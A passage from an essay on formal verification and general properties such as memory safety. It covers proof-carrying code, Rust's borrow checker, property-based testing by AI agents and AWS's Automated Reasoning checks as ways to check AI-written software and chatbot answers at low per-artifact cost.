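Ammann's new plan, published in May 2026, starts with cybersecurity. She hopes to move on to energy, transport, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools improve. One of the programme's aims is to make formal modelling and verification "more reusable". She lists as an open question how fast the programme can expand into other domains.

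ARIA gave other reasons for the change, and the nine application teams were only doing preparatory work, so none of this shows that reusable world models failed. But the programme no longer plans the large physical demonstrations that would have tested the amortization claim most directly, and it doesn't seem to have published any measurement of reuse between domains.

Software needs a smaller world model, which mainly describes what an attacker can do. The cybersecurity call still allows for a good deal of work on each new target. Teams in Ammann's programme are asked to work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component against a stated specification and threat model. An independent team then attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The call includes the attacks because the specification may be incomplete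 and the threat model may leave out real attack routes.

Each team would get £2.5 to £3.5 million for 10 to 15 months, so each cycle would cost roughly half a million pounds. That pays for building and proving as well as specifying, and a later target may build on an earlier one. The programme has since funded eight projects with £22 million, and the first were due to start in September 2026.

Teams must publish their specifications and proofs so others can reuse them. One of the call's example targets is a program that manages access to private networks built with WireGuard, a widely used encryption protocol. The team would ideally reuse an existing verified version of WireGuard and specify that each device can find and reach only what the access policy permits. Every organisation that installed the program could rely on that specification. Each would still have to decide on its own policy,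 and a mistake in the policy could let the wrong device in without violating the specification.

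## Checking every output against the same general properties

Each organisation sets its own network access policy, but none wants the program that enforces it to crash or overwrite memory. People can state these general requirements once and check them on any number of programs. In the formula for total cost, s and v then become part of F, leaving only p for each artifact, and AI has already made p much smaller. This approach comes closer than specification libraries or shared world models to removing the need to write a specification for each artifact.

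A program often still needs some annotations, which are notes in the code that the checker reads.

| General property | What it guarantees | What a program may still need |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use | Notes on how long a reference to some data stays valid |
| Type safety | No operation receives the wrong kind of value, such as text where it needs a number | Types for each function's inputs and outputs |
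| Absence of crashes | No division by zero, no reading past the end of a list, no uncaught exceptions | Preconditions and loop invariants |
| Information-flow limits | Secret inputs do not affect public outputs | Labels for what is secret, and a list of exceptions |
| Resource bounds | The program finishes, or stays within a limit on time or memory | The limit, and a quantity that shrinks on every pass through a loop |

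The information-flow requirement compares two runs of the same program. If the public inputs are the same, the public outputs must be the same too, whatever the secrets are:

output(public, secret₁) = output(public, secret₂)

A login page breaks this rule by design, because telling someone their guess was wrong reveals a little about the password, so somebody has to approve the exception.

Secrecy labels, permitted exceptions and resource limits are small pieces of specification that people still have to get right for each program. If nobody labels a field as secret, for example, the checker will let the program publish it. People don't need to review annotations that only help the checker, such as loop invariants.

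Livshits, at Imperial College London, describes more expressive types, which can require a number to be above zero or two matrices to have matching dimensions before a program multiplies them. These types are still quite reusable, but the more specific a type is to one program's purpose, the fewer other programs can use it.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a computer could safely run programs from sources it doesn't trust. The receiver, such as an operating system, publishes one safety policy, and every program arrives with its own proof:

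1. The producer derives a formula from the program's instructions. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
2. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
3. The receiver derives the formula again from the code it received, and checks the proof against it.
4. If the proof is valid, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes without checking it again.

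If someone alters the code on the way, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the proof still works, the altered program is safe too.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system that keeps a table with one entry per user, each containing a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may read its own entry, may change the data only if the tag isn't zero, and may not touch any other entry. If a program checks the tag before writing, the proof that it follows these rules is easy, because the write happens only when the tag isn't zero. A program that writes without checking has no valid proof. The operating system's designers write this policy once, and it applies to every program users install.

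Their main experiment used packet filters, small programs that choose which network packets an application receives. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. According to Necula, the filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in the standard system of the time, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory use as it ran.

The policy covered only memory, so a filter that discarded every packet would have met it. The general guarantee also does not cover whether a program finishes, though these filters had no loops and so could not run forever. Necula and Lee say that other policies could limit resource use.

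They saw the difficulty of generating proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Necula says the hardest part for programs with loops is usually finding the invariants. AI systems can now do much of this work, and the design suits them well because the receiver doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the program or the proof.

### Rust's borrow checker

Necula didn't expect separate proofs to scale to programs of realistic size, and thought having compilers produce the proofs was more promising. Rust's compiler checks memory safety every time someone builds a program, though it doesn't attach a proof. Its borrow checker tracks references, which let one part of a program use data that belongs to another.

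*You can't "turn off the borrow checker" in Rust* gives a short example. The program stores 5 in x, creates a read-only reference y to x, creates a second reference z that can change x, and then prints y. The compiler rejects the program because y is still in use when z is created. The rule matters more if x is a list, because adding an element through z could move the whole list to a new place in memory and leave y pointing to the old one.

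Rust programmers sometimes have to annotate how long a reference lasts, but they never have to specify memory safety itself. Memory safety doesn't rule out crashes, since a Rust program that tries to read past the end of a list stops with an error.

Some low-level code, such as code that controls hardware, can't follow the borrow checker's rules, so programmers put it in blocks marked "unsafe". The Rust documentation lists five actions that the language allows only in these blocks, including following a raw pointer. Rust's *Unsafe Operations* explains that an ordinary reference always points to valid data, but a raw pointer might not. The borrow checker still checks ordinary references inside an unsafe block, but the programmer has to work out what makes the five extra actions safe, so some of s and v returns for that code.

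*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust. Android's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million lines, a rate that would have produced about 5,000 in the Rust code. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that could hardly explain a difference this large.

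The one vulnerability was in unsafe code in a library that reads images, and Google fixed it before release. It would not have been exploitable anyway, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which turn an overflow into a crash.

AI-written Rust gets the same guarantee, since the compiler applies the same rules whoever wrote the program. Companies can also start other checks automatically. In the system that Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes, the contents of the codebase determine which verifiers run on the agent's changes, so nobody has to choose the checks for each change. For example, the Maven verifier runs if there is a configuration file for Maven, a tool for building Java programs.

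### A reset link that works twice

A program can pass all five of these checks and still let a stranger into someone's account. *The Verification Bottleneck in AI-Generated Software* (2026) describes a coding agent that built a password-reset feature in about five minutes. The feature emailed the user a link for choosing a new password, but the link still worked after it had been used, so anyone who later found the email could have changed the password again. The request did not include a requirement that a link work only once.

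Suppose the function is written in safe Rust and the link contains a random code, called a token. The function looks up the token, checks that it belongs to an account, and saves the new password. It uses only its own memory and the right types, and it returns an error message for an unknown token instead of crashing. It sends no secrets to anyone, and it always finishes because it does only one lookup and one update. These properties hold no matter how many times the token has already been used to reset the password.

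The missing requirement is about the whole history of the system:

for every token t, the number of successful resets using t is at most 1

In the real case, the developer had written a behavioural test before the agent started. The test opened the link a second time and failed. The agent read the failure message and fixed the code. The whole process took about 20 minutes, most of it unattended.

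The test was still incomplete. In a follow-up article, *The Contract Discovery Bottleneck*, the developer describes a reader's question about two requests that arrive at the same moment:

| Step | Request A | Request B | Token's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the token | | Unused |
| 2 | | Checks the token | Unused |
| 3 | Changes the password | | Used |
| 4 | | Changes the password again | Used |

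Unlike a test that opens the link twice in a row, the formal requirement covers this case, as long as the model of the server allows requests to overlap. To meet the requirement, the server has to check the token and mark it as used in one indivisible step.

A server that refused every reset would also have at most one success per token. A fuller specification would add that:

- the first use of a valid token succeeds, if it comes before the token expires;
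- it changes the password of the account that requested it, and no other; and
- the new password then works and the old one doesn't.

Almost every website with passwords needs these rules, so they belong in a library. Rules for single-use tokens would also serve discount codes and payment approvals. But an invitation link for a class of 30 students should work 30 times, so someone has to specify which links are single-use. The original request left this out, though a one-word annotation might be enough to supply it.

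A type system can help enforce part of the rule that a reset link works only once. Rust can stop a program from using the same value twice, and Necula suggested that linear logic, in which using an assumption can consume it, might express similar rules in a safety policy. But a reset link is text in an email, and each time someone opens it, the server creates a new value from that text. Rust treats these values as unrelated, so only the server's stored record shows that the token has already been used.

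An AI system could propose the rule, and most current models can probably state that reset links should expire after one use. But according to the follow-up article, a model that omits a rule when writing the code may also omit it when writing the specification. The article suggests checking proposals against a list of past incidents, which many projects could share.

### Properties that recur

Between memory safety, which applies to every program, and the rules for one feature, there are patterns that fit many programs but not all of them. If a program encodes data and later decodes it, the result should usually be the original. Lean-zip's main theorem has this form. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave an AI agent a list of such patterns, including these:

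| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Round trip | decode(encode(x)) = x |
| Invariant | Filtering a list never makes it longer |
| Repetition changes nothing | f(f(x)) = f(x) |
| Two versions agree | fast(x) = slow(x) |
| Related inputs give related outputs | sin(π − x) = sin(x) |
| No crash on valid input | A parser accepts any well-formed file |

A general property can be written once and reused, but someone has to decide which artifacts it applies to. For example, a photo format that discards detail to save space should fail a round-trip test, which checks that decoding an encoded file returns the original. Choosing properties from a list is easier than writing a new specification for each artifact, and AI can often do it.

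The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties that they supported, and wrote property-based tests. In this kind of test, the developer states a property and the type of input it covers, and a tool generates many inputs to try to find one that breaks the property. The study used Hypothesis as the tool, and Hatfield-Dodds was one of its co-authors. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the code or the test was wrong before reporting a bug.

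Maaz and colleagues ran it on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports for $5,474, or $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 and judged 28 valid, including 16 they would report to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports Claude gave the highest possible score, 18 were valid.

One bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers, sometimes returned negative ones because of a rounding problem. Another bug was in a function that splits a dictionary into pieces. The pieces should have combined to form the original, but the function kept returning the first one. Maintainers accepted fixes for both bugs.

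Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug. This assumes that 56% of all the reports were valid, but the sample came only from the 80% that Claude had scored highest, so the true cost may be higher. The figure also leaves out the time people spent on review. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a second round in which three paid experts reviewed the most serious reports, spending an average of an hour per bug. They say this review was more careful than they would be with their own code. But even ten minutes of an engineer's time would probably cost more than the $5.56 that each report cost.

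For some bug reports, only the maintainers could say what the right property was, because their intentions weren't in the code. For example, the agent tested whether a function for calculating the date of Easter always returned a Sunday, and reported a bug because for some years it didn't. The maintainers replied that the function was using the older Julian calendar and that the result was intended.

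Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* describes a tool that instead checks AI-written code against what the user wants it to do. An AI agent drafts the requirements for a new program, the user can revise them, and the tool turns them into property-based tests. This makes specifications easier to use, but each new program still needs its own requirements.

### Why testing is weaker than proof

A property-based test can disprove a property but not prove it. Suppose a function takes one 64-bit number and fails for a single value. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of finding that value. Real tools do better because they favour values likely to cause failures, such as zero, but they can't cover every input as a proof can.

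*PBT-Bench* tests how well AI agents handle this problem. It contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries and designed so that random inputs generated with the usual settings almost never trigger them. To find a bug, an agent must work out from the documentation which property should hold and which unusual inputs might break it.

Testing works on ordinary Python without a formal model of the language, and a failed test gives the developer an example to look at. But a proof is much more valuable for memory safety, where an attacker may need only one overlooked input.

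### One organisation's rules, many AI answers

An organisation can also write its own rules and check every AI output against them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does this for chatbots. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. Language models translate a policy document into logical rules, which people can review. Three models later translate each of the chatbot's answers into logic, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

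The example is a park with a $50 entrance fee and a lower price in the low season. Seniors get a discount, and visitors can pay part of the fee with credits that they buy cheaply in advance. Using credits reduces the senior discount. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The price is $35.75 without credits, but the visitor could get in for $35.34 by buying 15 credits, so the chatbot's answer is wrong. The solver found both cases, while two of Anthropic's models had accepted the answer.

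AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. An and colleagues' results show that this needs careful reading. They tested the service on questions about 59 documents, with rules that nobody had reviewed, and compared it with language models that judged the answers directly:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) |
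|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 169 | 10 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Three AI judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 |
| One AI judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 |

The service made ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which An and colleagues report as 99.4% soundness. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The actual service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and only 42.4% of all its decisions were right. Of the answers it approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% for the single AI judge. Language models translated both the rules and the answers for the solver, so errors could enter in translation even if the solver's logic is flawless.

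Reviewing the rules helps. After the team spent several person-hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 wrong ones, down from two. The test set was small, and the team had used some of its questions while making the corrections. Much of the work dealt with ambiguities in the policy. For instance, it offers a refund if a flight is at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the flight anyway can claim it.

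Even ten hours of review comes to less than four seconds per answer over 10,000 answers. An and colleagues say the work is amortized in this way, which is true of writing the rules. But correct answers that the service doesn't approve create more work. At the Ryanair rate, it would hold back about 5,450 of 10,000 correct answers, and a person spending a minute on each would need 91 hours. A chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise some of them before a person reviews them. In a test on customer-facing policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds.

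The rules cover only what their writers thought to include. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules mention doctor's notes but not whether they are genuine, the service may approve this. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools that reduce the manual work of improving the rules, which should further reduce the effort shared across outputs.

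The same approach can check an AI agent's actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks each action an agent proposes against a reviewed policy, taking into account what the agent has already done. Such a policy could forbid a second refund for the same order, just as the reset function needed a rule against using a token twice. Checking beforehand is especially useful for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

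Shared rules can be hard to check even when they are short. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people reviewing changes to cloud access policies, which determine who may use which data. On the hardest task, the reviewers' accuracy was 39%, rising to 93% when a tool showed them a precise summary of the requests the policy would allow. An organisation can justify spending more time checking such a policy than a single output, because every later decision relies on it.

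### Which failures matter most

Critics object that general properties miss the failures people care about most. As Dodds noted for Galois, a memory-safe Rust program can still do the wrong thing. The reset link supports this objection, and Android's figures partly support it too. In 2025, memory-safety problems fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. A borrow checker doesn't address the other kinds, although their share is this large partly because Google has prevented so many memory errors.

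More general properties won't catch all the remaining bugs. Park and Yun (2026) write in *Agentic Fuzzing* that logic bugs are hard for automatic tools to find because reaching one often takes several steps that produce no distinctive signal. Similar bugs also appear in programs too different for one pattern to match. Park and Yun use AI agents that start from past bugs and reason about where else the same mistake might occur. This approach can find more bugs without anyone writing a specification for each program, but it doesn't prove that none remain.

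The argument for general properties is that they remove whole classes of attack and take very little work per artifact. Memory errors are unusually valuable to attackers, who can combine several of them to get past other defences. Preventing them may even save time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes at Google spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The Rust and C++ programmers overlap but aren't identical, so some of the difference may come from who chooses Rust and what they use it for.

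A team can run the same general checks on every AI-written change without adding to its specification work. But these checks don't cover what a new feature should do, so they don't reduce the work of specifying it. This gap is large because about two-thirds of agents' changes alter what a program does.

More specific proofs also depend on general properties. Suppose a team proves that its reset function accepts each token only once, but another part of the program can write anywhere in memory. That part could mark a used token as unused, and the reset link would work again. The proof about tokens therefore protects accounts only if the rest of the program is memory-safe.
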